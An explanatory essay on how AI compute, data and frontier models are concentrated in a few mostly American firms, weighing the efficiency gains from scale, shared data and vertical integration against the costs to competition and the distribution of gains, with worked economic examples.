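# Concentration of data and compute in a few AI firms: the efficiency case and its distributional and political costs

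## Who holds the compute, the data and the models

AI products such as ChatGPT run on foundation models, which are large models trained on a broad body of data that people can adapt to many uses. Training these models and running them for users (inference) both take a great deal of computing capacity, or compute. A small group of American companies owns most of the world's AI compute. Some of them also build leading models, hold large stores of data about their users, and run the search engines and social networks through which people encounter AI output. Economists, competition authorities and political thinkers disagree about the consequences of this concentration. Large producers may make AI more cheaply than small ones could, but they may also be able to keep the savings.

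### The layers of supply

*Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti of the Bank for International Settlements, divides the industry into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. Distribution, the channels through which applications reach users, comes on top of these. Concentration and the quality of the evidence both vary a good deal from layer to layer.

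Chips are the most concentrated. The main type used in AI is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which carries out many calculations at once. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD, divides chip production into design, fabrication, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. Nvidia, an American design company, held 90 per cent of the GPU market in 2023, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). That share excludes the specialised chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Trainium respectively. Nvidia's share is smaller when these are included and chips are weighted by computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of over 13 million of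 its H100 chips, about two-thirds of a world total of roughly 20 million.

Nvidia's share may have fallen further since. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in October that OpenAI planned to buy Google's chips and that Oracle would rent them out to its cloud customers. So Google, which already runs a cloud business and builds its own models, is emerging as a second large seller of chips.

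Cloud companies buy chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out the capacity. The three largest (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) had 74 per cent of the world cloud market in 2023, according to the OECD. That figure covers all cloud services, not just AI.

The OECD brief gives no market share for data, and nobody has a count of data comparable to the count of chips. According to the brief, data can become concentrated when a developer signs an exclusive deal with the owner of a valuable collection, or when a company with many users gathers more data from them, improves its product and attracts still more users. The companies with the largest user bases gain most from the second process. Data are nonrival, meaning many developers can use the same text at once, so a large holding by one company does not by itself leave less for the others.

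The model layer looks more crowded. The OECD's count of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and its count of active text models rose from 22 to 453. But only eight developers, up from two about three years earlier, offered a model that no rival beat on both quality and price. Almost all the leading models come from the United States or China. Some are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model instead of buying access from the developer.

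Applications and distribution are the hardest layers to measure. The OECD lists the risks there (default settings, exclusive deals, and the bundling of AI with products people already have) but gives no market shares. Distribution matters even to a leading developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earned roughly $1 billion in 2025 from customers who used Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI puts this at 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from running models.

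Several companies work in more than one layer, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs chips, rents out computers, trains the Gemini models and puts AI answers in its search engine. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found in February 2026 that large American technology firms operate across all the layers, according to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*.

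### Who owns the compute

Compute is the best-documented layer, largely because of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of one Nvidia H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores differences in memory and workload, and actual performance can differ from it.

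On this measure Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest American hyperscalers (companies that run data centres on the greatest scale), owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of those to Google's own TPUs. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

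Companies rarely disclose their chip purchases, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates them. It starts from Nvidia's statements to investors that the five hyperscalers accounted for a little over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, then divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. The hyperscalers' estimated share of all compute is higher than their share of Nvidia's sales, mainly because Epoch credits Google and Amazon with every chip made to their own designs. Epoch also treats a data centre as owned by the technology company that controls it, even where outside investors hold part of it.

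The 71 per cent figure is a year old, and none of the ten newest findings in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* at the start of December 2026 revises it. Epoch expected in May that the world's stock of AI compute would roughly triple during 2026, as it had in 2025. If it does, two-thirds of the compute in place at the end of 2026 will be newer than the estimate. The evidence on whether the hyperscalers' share has since risen or fallen is mixed. Nvidia reported that customers outside the top five led its growth around the turn of the year, which would lower the share. But shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, which would raise it, at least for the chips that Google keeps.

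### Who uses it

The owner of a chip is often not its user. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Hyperscalers rent their chips to other companies, supply them to their own AI laboratories, and use them to run products such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements appear on Instagram. Epoch does not know which of these uses is largest. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

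Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, concluded that the five best-equipped developers of frontier models, the most capable models of the day, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to people running open-weight models, and to recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics. In September Epoch followed up with estimates for each developer, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

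| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
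| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how long chips take to go into service. Epoch estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips enter use one quarter after sale, and about 12 million if they take two. The five developers' share is roughly 38 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second. Their share is therefore more likely to be below half, but a slow roll-out of chips would put it above.

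The estimates also differ in quality. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it used (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), and Epoch converted that into chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a rival, guessed at Anthropic's capacity. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither parent company discloses how it divides its chips between its laboratory and its other uses.

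The use of compute is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a reported $6.8 billion in all of 2025. In a simple illustration Epoch gave in May, two developers together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Epoch rightly called the illustration naïve, since the developers would need the revenue to pay for that much compute.

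### Ties between cloud companies and developers

Renting compute ties the two leading independent developers closely to the hyperscalers. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips, then added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its sister site, and Parekh put Anthropic's commitments tied to Google's chips at roughly $400 billion.

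Some cloud companies also invest in the AI developers that rent computing power from them. Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, so part of the money a cloud company invests can return to it as payment for computing. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, examined these partnerships in a January 2025 report. Jackson and Hogg describe growing cross-shareholdings as a common feature of AI infrastructure, and they warn that a partnership can extend a company's market power while remaining too small to require notification to the merger authorities.

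The partners also share revenue, on terms that differ from pair to pair. When a customer uses Claude through a cloud company's service, Anthropic pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share, reportedly about half of the gross margin. Epoch AI reports that these payments came to $360 million in 2025, or 8 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Microsoft paid OpenAI 20 per cent of its revenue from the OpenAI models it hosted until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. The same amendment moved Microsoft from exclusive rights towards a non-exclusive licence, according to KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*, an unsigned online history.

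Some companies supply computing capacity to their own competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. The OECD sees a risk of foreclosure, meaning that a company that controls an input could deny it to rivals or give them worse terms. So far, though, cloud companies have made large deals to sell capacity to their laboratories' competitors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have added suppliers. But most of the new suppliers are among the same few owners of compute, and a developer in dispute with two or three of them would have few alternatives.

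### What the largest firms are spending

The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment (capital expenditure) in 2025, and the OECD cites forecasts of $660 billion for 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the 2026 figure at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the companies' actual combined spending at $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. Four quarters at the newer rate would total about $624 billion, so spending would have to rise further to reach either forecast.

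Some of this spending goes on leases and power contracts for future data centres, and Amazon's total includes warehouses for its retail business. Still, the effect shows up in national statistics. Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5 per cent of national output in the third quarter of 2026, about double its average from 2009 to 2024.

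Even these companies are straining to pay for it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, forcing them to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. A newcomer faces the same bills without profits from a search engine or online shop to help pay them. The spending helps explain why there are so few owners, but it is weak evidence of whether they are making excessive profits, because most of the money goes out before the returns come in.

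### Cost, power and surplus

Economists use a few terms to debate whether this concentration is good or bad. A *fixed cost* does not change with the amount a firm produces. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Its owner has spent the $38 billion whether the chips are busy or idle. *Marginal cost* is the cost of producing one more unit. For an existing model, it is mostly the electricity and chip time for one more answer.

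The cost of training a model is spread over all the answers it gives, so the average cost per answer falls as output grows. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run. Each answer costs 11 cents on average if the model gives 10 billion answers, and 2 cents if it gives 100 billion. Economists call this fall in average cost an economy of scale. If it continues across the whole market, one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than two could, and the market is a natural monopoly.

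A seller has *market power* if it can keep its price above marginal cost without losing its customers, as the only pharmacy on an island can. The definition needs care in AI because developers must charge some margin over marginal cost to recover the cost of training a model. In the example above, a developer that charged one cent per answer would never recover the $1 billion. *Rent* is income beyond what was needed to bring a firm or a resource into the market. If a company would have built a data centre for a return of $3 billion a year and it earns $5 billion, the extra $2 billion is rent.

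*Consumer surplus* is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Suppose a translator would pay up to $50 a month for an AI subscription that costs the seller $5 a month to provide. At a price of $20, the translator gains $30 and the seller gains $15 towards its fixed costs, for a *total surplus* of $45. At $45, the total is the same, but the translator gets $5 of it and the seller $40. At $60, the translator does not buy, so there is no surplus.

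Efficiency concerns the size of the total surplus, and distribution concerns who gets it. The price rise from $20 to $45 changes only the distribution, while the rise to $60 reduces the total. A merger or a price rise can therefore leave total surplus unchanged, or even increase it, and still make most customers worse off. This is why two economists can agree on every number in a case and disagree about whether to object.

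A *network effect* makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is worthless with one user and hard to leave once all your friends have it. In a data feedback loop, the product improves by learning from its users, so a search engine that learns from clicks gives better results even to someone who does not care who else uses it. The two often occur together, and either can cause tipping, in which a market with several rivals moves quickly to one dominant firm.

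Concentration describes the number of sellers and their market shares, and it does not establish market power. Two petrol stations on opposite corners form a very concentrated local market, yet if drivers can see both prices, neither station can charge much above cost. Even a single seller may have to keep its price down if a competitor could enter easily, in what economists call a contestable market. The model layer has few leaders, but the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. This is good but not conclusive evidence of rivalry, because the cost of running models was also falling and the index does not show the margin between price and cost. Rental prices for GPUs, by contrast, rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Epoch attributed the rise to a shortage as Anthropic and OpenAI bought up capacity,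 and a shortage raises prices whether or not any seller has market power.

People draw four main conclusions from these facts. Defenders of scale argue that a few large developers can spread enormous fixed costs and pool data that many can use at once, so society gets more AI for less money. Others expect competition between developers, together with open-weight models, to pass most of the gains to users through lower prices and better products. Critics concerned with distribution may grant that scale saves money, but they expect a few sellers to keep much of the saving as rent, at the expense of customers, workers and countries that own none of the infrastructure. Others object on political grounds, even if prices are low, because a company that controls an input everyone needs can decide who gets it and on what terms, and can use its wealth to influence the rules. Much of the disagreement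 is about whether data and habit protect the leading firm, how many frontier developers the market can support, and who has gained so far. The answers also affect the choice of remedy among competition law, regulated access to private systems, public provision and cooperative ownership.

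## The efficiency case for a few large developers

Defenders of scale begin with the fixed cost of training. If thirty companies each build a leading model, the world pays thirty times for much the same research. If only three do, the money saved can go to serving users or building something better.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He compared AI with cloud computing, where three or perhaps four companies share the market because entry takes so much capital and skill. A newcomer with $100 billion would still have to learn everything the established companies already know how to do, and its entry would lower the profits that attracted it. Amodei expected the surviving companies to earn margins that were neither zero nor astronomical. He did not expect a monopoly, which he thought usually comes from network effects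 like Facebook's. He has an interest in this conclusion because Anthropic would probably be one of the survivors, but academic economists describe the costs in much the same way.

### What a model costs

Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue in *Concentrating intelligence* that the cost structure of foundation models creates a tendency towards concentration, and possibly natural monopoly. Their 2024 working-paper version divides a developer's costs into three parts.

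The largest fixed cost is pre-training, in which the developer runs a vast body of text and other data through a new model until the model predicts it well. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a finding that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year. Such estimates usually leave out the failed and trial runs before the final training run, so they understate the fixed cost.

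A developer then pays a smaller fixed cost to adapt the model to each use. This step, called fine-tuning, takes less time, data and compute than pre-training, though its cost includes the wages of people who label data and rate the model's answers. The company adopting the model often already has the data. A hospital group, for instance, can use its own treatment records.

The last cost comes from each use of a model. In late 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from GPT-4o, a price Korinek and Vipra thought was close to the cost of producing them.

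Amodei used round numbers to describe a model that costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run and brings in $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. The company still loses money that year because it is spending $10 billion to train the next model. Unlike a railway, which uses its track for decades, a developer pays its fixed cost again with every generation of model, and so far that cost has risen each time.

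### Scale, scope and natural monopoly

Pre-training a model costs F, adapting it to one application costs f, and each use costs c. A developer with one application and q uses has a total cost of F + f + cq and an average cost per use of (F + f)/q + c. This average falls towards c as q grows, which is an economy of scale.

This cost structure also produces economies of scope, since one model can correct prose, plan holidays, check computer code and answer questions about health. Suppose pre-training costs $1 billion and each adaptation costs $50 million. One developer can cover ten applications for $1.5 billion in fixed costs, while ten specialists who each pre-trained a model would spend $10.5 billion. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives the general condition for two products as C(q1, q2) < C(q1, 0) + C(0, q2), meaning that one firm can make both for less than two separate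 firms could. With the costs above, one firm would save $1 billion on two products, because it pre-trains one model instead of two.

Joskow defines natural monopoly in the same spirit. A market with total output Q is a natural monopoly if

C(Q) < C(q1) + C(q2) + … + C(qk)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more firms, at every output that buyers might demand. Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive. Costs of the form F + cq always have it, because k firms pay F k times and one firm pays it once. Falling average cost is sufficient for the property when there is one product, but it is not necessary. Joskow's example is a firm with costs of 1 + q², whose average cost starts to rise once output passes 1. One such firm is still cheaper than two until output reaches about 1.41, because a second firm would have to pay the fixed cost of 1 again.

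A firm with several products is a natural monopoly if it has economies of scope and the average extra cost of each product falls as its output rises. In Korinek and Vipra's cost structure, the average extra cost of an application is f/q + c, which falls as output q rises. Taken literally, this structure makes foundation models a natural monopoly at any size of market.

The definition of a natural monopoly, however, assumes that every developer's model is the same product and that all firms have the same technology and pay the same prices for inputs. It describes costs and demand but doesn't predict how many sellers there will be. Eight developers can compete in a natural monopoly, though this is wasteful, and a single firm can dominate a market that two could serve at the same total cost.

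Another weakness of the argument from scope is that the ten specialists can avoid spending $10.5 billion without merging. They can rent one developer's model or download an open-weight one, then pay only to adapt it. Economies of scope therefore favour a small number of pre-trained models, but they do not limit how many companies can build on them.

The same cost pattern may spread to the businesses that use AI. *AI and the Economy* (2026) expects industries that rely heavily on AI to become more concentrated than others. It cites a press report that Medvi, a telehealth company with two employees, was on course for about $1.8 billion in annual revenue. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also finds a tendency toward concentration wherever AI agents give a firm falling marginal costs, but does not settle how this would affect consumers.

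### Keeping chips busy

Large providers also save money when running models. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic that follows. A chip serving one person therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory. If a hundred people's requests are in progress, the chip can read the parameters once and do the arithmetic for all of them, a technique called batching.

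Yuan and Long (2026) calculate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that an Nvidia H100 needs about 148 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied with an ordinary model. With DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, it would need about 4,700. Each token passes through only eight of that model's 256 specialised parts, so users' requests scatter and fewer of them share each reading of memory. A server with eight chips has room for only about 2,200 conversations, so large operators spread the model over clusters of 96 to 320 chips that serve thousands of users at once.

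Large clusters can run a model at a much lower cost per token than small servers. Yuan and Long estimate that DeepSeek-R1 costs about $21 per million tokens on an eight-chip server with sixteen users and $0.26 on a full cluster of 96 chips, about one-eightieth as much. Their paper promotes a different type of chip for small operators, and the sixteen-user comparison is unfavorable to the eight-chip server. The server's cost falls to $9.41 per million tokens if it serves a hundred people at less than reading speed, but that is still about 36 times the cluster's cost.

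Measurements on smaller models show the same pattern. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran the open-weight model Mixtral on two rented H100s and varied only the request rate. A million tokens cost $15.25 at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. Another model in the same tests cost 36 times as much at one request a second as at full load. On an older Nvidia chip the ratio fell to between 7 and 11, partly because idle time on a cheaper chip wastes less money.

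However, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) found that the marginal cost of serving a model falls at first and that returns to scale then diminish. *SnowballCost* (2026) explains that long answers use up the gains sooner because the chip has to read each conversation's working memory separately, and that memory grows as the answer lengthens. Output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous requests when answers were short, but batching raised it only about 19- to 23-fold, depending on the software, when answers were 32,000 tokens long. AI agents that work for hours produce a lot of text, so they probably benefit less from batching than chatbots do.

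Yuan and Long estimate that a suitable cluster costs $4 million to $13 million, which is too much for a small hospital with a few dozen users but a tiny share of a hyperscaler's budget. Once a provider can fill several clusters, adding users saves little more. Batching is therefore a good reason for a small organisation not to run its own frontier model, but it does little to justify having three developers rather than twenty. The saving also goes to whoever pools the requests, which may be a cloud company running models that other firms developed. The case for having few developers rests mainly on the cost of training.

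### A worked example

A simple market with illustrative numbers shows how that fixed cost affects buyers and sellers. Let the price be P = 12 − Q, where Q is the total quantity of AI service sold. Each use costs a developer 2, and each developer must spend 10 on training before it can sell anything.

A monopolist earns (12 − Q − 2)Q − 10, which is highest when Q is 5 and the price is 7. Now suppose two developers with identical models each choose how much to sell, taking the other's quantity as given, and the price then adjusts until everything sells. This is Cournot competition, the same model Amodei used to explain why a few AI companies could keep positive margins. Each developer's best quantity is half the difference between 10 and the other's sales, so each sells 3.33.

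| Arrangement | Price | Quantity | Consumer surplus | Developers' profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monopolist | 7 | 5 | 12.5 | 15 | 27.5 |
| Two Cournot rivals | 5.33 | 6.67 | 22.2 | 2.2 | 24.4 |
| One developer held to average cost | 3.13 | 8.87 | 39.4 | 0 | 39.4 |
| Price at marginal cost, fixed cost paid publicly | 2 | 10 | 50 | 0 (taxpayers pay 10) | 40 |

Total surplus is 3.1 higher under monopoly than under duopoly. A second developer lowers the price and adds sales worth 6.9 more than they cost to supply, but it spends 10 on training. Buyers gain 9.7 from the duopoly, while the developers lose 12.8. Anyone who thinks a dollar for buyers matters at least 1.3 times as much as a dollar for a developer's owners should choose the duopoly.

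The result also depends on the size of the market. If the number of buyers doubles and training still costs 10, the duopoly's total is 68.9 and the monopoly's 65, so the second developer now adds more than its training costs. An essay at Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* criticizes natural monopoly theory in general for taking demand and technology as fixed, when growth in demand or a change in technology can end the monopoly. Growth makes room for a second developer only if it outpaces the fixed cost, and Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether training bills or expected profits would rise faster. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, considers the question still open in December 2026. In his four scenarios, AI becomes a business for only the largest technology companies if scaling keeps paying off and each generation of models needs more compute, proprietary data and capital than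 the last.

### Low cost and low price

The monopolist in the first row of the table and the regulated developer in the third have the same technology, but the monopolist charges 7 and the regulated developer charges 3.13. The price therefore depends on what restrains the seller as well as on its costs. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) proves a related result for an AI sector that employs two kinds of labour. A monopolist combines them in the same proportions as competing firms would, so its mix is just as efficient, but it produces less.

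Advocates of scale can reply that the threat of entry will restrain prices. Joskow sets out when it would. If firms could enter and leave without losing their fixed costs, a rival could profitably undercut any price above 3.13, so a single firm would have to sell at average cost even without a regulator. Training costs do not meet this condition. A developer that leaves the market can rent its chips to someone else, but it cannot recover what it spent on a training run, which makes that cost sunk. A potential rival also has to consider that the established developer, having already paid for its own training, could cut its price to just above 2 and still do better than by closing down. The prospect of such a cut can keep a rival out even when the current price is 7.

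New developers have entered the market nonetheless. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three of a leaderboard based on users' preferences. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the market was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough. In 2024 they also reported that leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models, as one expects when rivals with near-identical products keep undercutting each other. In the example, such competition would drive the price to 2 and leave each developer with a loss of 10, so it could not last without outside funding. By February 2026 Amodei was describing the industry's gross margins as very positive. Margins had to recover somewhat for developers to pay for training at all, but the recovery also means that 2024 prices are a poor guide to prices in a settled market.

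The table's two cheapest arrangements have their own difficulties. Holding a developer to average cost requires a regulator who knows its costs, a problem covered in the later discussion of access by law. Marginal-cost pricing adds only 0.6 to the total and requires 10 of public money. The advantage disappears if raising that money through taxes wastes more than about 6 per cent of it. A seller whose price follows marginal cost can also raise that price by building too little capacity, as *The Inefficiency of Marginal-Cost Pricing and The Apparent Rigidity of Prices* points out. This matters in a business that is already short of chips. Meta voluntarily came close to marginal-cost pricing when it gave away its Llama models, since copying a trained model costs almost nothing. It could bear the cost of training because it earned its money from advertising.

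### One owner for several layers

Defenders of large companies also point to the savings from vertical integration, one of which comes from avoiding double markups. Suppose, in the example above, that the cost of 2 per use is entirely compute, and that a separate company with no competitors supplies it. That company's most profitable price to the developer is 7. The developer adds its own margin and charges users 9.5, and sales fall to 2.5. If one company owned both layers, it would charge users 7 and sell 5. Combining the companies would raise their total profit before training costs from 18.75 to 25, and consumer surplus from 3.1 to 12.5. The separate developer earns only 6.25, less than the cost of training, so it might never build the model.

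According to *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, Markus' Academy's notes on a November 2024 talk by Korinek, Nvidia had a gross margin of 75 per cent, meaning it sold its chips for about four times their direct cost. A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, can avoid paying that margin, although it has to pay for the design work. But integration removes a double markup only where a supplier already has the power to charge a markup, and stronger competition among chip makers would lower the same price without a merger.

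Contracts can sometimes achieve the same result. If a supplier takes a share of the developer's gross margin instead of charging a high price per chip-hour, the developer's most profitable retail price does not change, because the price that maximizes the total margin also maximizes the developer's share of it. Anthropic reportedly shares its margin with cloud companies in roughly this way, though it also pays them for the compute.

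Integration also reduces the risk of hold-up, which arises when one company has made an investment that is worth much less with any other partner. A developer that has written its software for one supplier's chips cannot easily leave, and the supplier can use that to demand better terms. Korinek and Vipra saw this risk for OpenAI when Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider and was also developing its own models. The two companies have since loosened that arrangement.

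Long contracts protect a developer against hold-up but expose it to its own forecasting errors. Amodei said that developers reserve data centres one to two years ahead and that one whose revenue arrived a year late could go bankrupt. Buying compute at short notice is also costly. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the swing to the $5 billion of short-term compute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported the same swing.

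This is weak evidence for integration. Anthropic paid high prices because of a general shortage, and there is no sign that a supplier exploited its dependence. The shortage affects Google too, since it cannot rent out the chips its own laboratory uses, even though they would now earn a higher price. Google's main advantage is that it can move idle chips to its cloud or search business if demand for its models is lower than expected. Korinek and Vipra weigh these gains against the risk of foreclosure and the loss of independent companies trying different ideas.

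### What duplicated research buys

The example treats the second developer's training bill as pure waste, which it would be if both developers built the same model. But Amodei said that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different kinds of coding and differ in style, and that models differ from one another more than cloud services do. In the example, the duopoly would match the single developer if buyers valued the choice of two models at 3.1. A single developer could offer several models, but it would have less reason to, because a new model would draw many of its customers from the developer's existing ones. However, *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that specialised models can outperform general ones in their niche and still fail to attract users, who prefer a single interface that does everything.

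A second developer also protects against error. Korinek warned in his talk that if much of the economy relies on a few models, one mistake or cyberattack could spread through all of it. In research, if each developer has a one-in-ten chance of taking a wrong turn, two independent developers will both do so only 1 per cent of the time. But leading developers train on similar text, hire from each other and copy methods that work, so they may well make the same mistake. A second developer protects most when it takes a different approach, which is also when its research duplicates the least.

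Rivalry may also speed up invention. Between March 2023 and November 2024 OpenAI released seven updates to GPT-4, several of them shortly after a competitor had taken first place on the leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra report that the cost of producing a given amount of output fell by 92 per cent over those 20 months. In the worked example, the duopoly would match the monopoly's total if rivalry lowered the cost per use by only 17 per cent, from 2 to about 1.66, and the monopolist made no such improvement. Nobody knows how much of the 92 per cent a monopolist would have achieved, since chips and methods were improving anyway, but the timing of the releases suggests that competition affected at least their pace.

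One developer with the whole research budget would build a better model than two with half each, but the advantage is smaller than one might think because each doubling of compute brings a smaller improvement than the one before. Amodei made a similar point about his own business. He said that raising the share of compute used for research from 50 to 70 per cent would make a model only 1.4 times larger, and he thought the money might do more good elsewhere. These diminishing returns weaken the case for pooling all research in one company. However, *Beyond Monoliths* warns that competing developers have reason to test less thoroughly for risks so that they can release sooner, and the surplus figures in the table do not account for this.

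## The efficiency case for pooling data, and the costs its price leaves out

Data are nonrival and cost almost nothing to copy, so keeping them from someone who could use them wastes a nearly free benefit. That is a good reason to pool data, but it does not settle who should hold the pool. It also leaves out the people the data describe and the writers and artists whose work is used to train models.

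### Who should own data

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, compare different owners. In their model every purchase creates one piece of data, as each mile in a self-driving car adds to the record of how people drive. A firm's output Y depends on its workers L and on the data D it can use:

Y = D^η × L

The exponent η measures how much data matter. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.06, so doubling a firm's data raises its output by about 4 per cent. A firm can learn from its own customers and from data that other firms sell to it. The other firms together have far more data than any single firm, so most of the possible gain comes from sharing.

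Selling data is risky, though, because a competitor may use the data to displace the seller. In the main example, a firm that sold all its data would face a 20 per cent chance each year of losing its market. Consumers also lose privacy when firms use their data, a loss equal to a tenth of their consumption if every firm had all the data. The table shows the results, with consumption and welfare (which also counts privacy and growth) as percentages of the best possible outcome.

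| Arrangement | Share of its own data a firm uses | Share it passes to other firms | Consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 56% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 49% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Firms own data | 100% | 13% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Government bans sales | 100% | 0% | 49% | 39.6% |

A firm that owns its customers' data uses all of it, which is more than the customers would like, but sells only 13 per cent to other firms. This keeps its yearly risk of being displaced at 0.3 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent if it sold the amount that would be best for society. Consumers who own their data don't face this risk, so they sell to any firm that pays enough to make up for their loss of privacy. If data sales are banned, each firm can learn only from its own customers, and consumption falls by half.

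Jones and Tonetti call these numbers an illustration, and the very bad result of the ban depends on two assumptions. The first is that more data always help. They have some evidence for this, since errors in image recognition kept falling by about 6 per cent with each doubling of the training images, up to 300 million. The second is that every firm's data are equally useful to the others. They cite evidence against this from a study of Amazon, whose forecasts for a product improved with more weeks of that product's sales but hardly at all with more products in the same category.

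Jones and Tonetti's preference for consumer ownership holds up better. When they varied the risk of displacement and the value of privacy, firm ownership sometimes came out ahead, but never by as much as 1 per cent. Their result does assume that consumers can't promise their data to a single buyer. If they could, a firm might pay for exclusive rights and hoard the data, as it would under firm ownership. The CGO's *Is Data Nonrivalrous* adds that the conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. In their model, data are a free by-product of sales. But labelling a medical scan takes a radiologist's time, and someone who had to share the labelled scan with everybody might not label it.

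### One pool or many users

Suppose five hospital groups each have 100,000 labelled pictures of skin lesions and train software to spot cancer. If every group could use all 500,000, the software would make about an eighth fewer errors at the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate. The hospitals could pool their pictures by merging or by licensing them to one another, and the software would be equally accurate either way. But a merger would leave patients with only one hospital group to choose from.

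Jones and Tonetti note that the firms in their model would like to merge into a single firm for the whole economy, because a firm can use all its own data freely. But the gain in their model comes from many firms using the same data, and merging is only one way to get it. They also warn that a large stock of data may keep newcomers out. Whether this happens in AI depends partly on data feedback loops, which need separate evidence.

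Defenders of a single large holder can answer that other ways of pooling data often fail. Competing hospitals may refuse to license their pictures, and a seller cannot easily stop a buyer from passing them on. A merged group has no reason to withhold pictures from its own hospitals. If the only alternative to one pool of 500,000 pictures is five separate collections of 100,000, the single pool gives better diagnoses, which patients have to weigh against higher prices. This argument is fair where contracts are impractical, but it is weaker where firms can license data at reasonable cost or a government can order them to share it.

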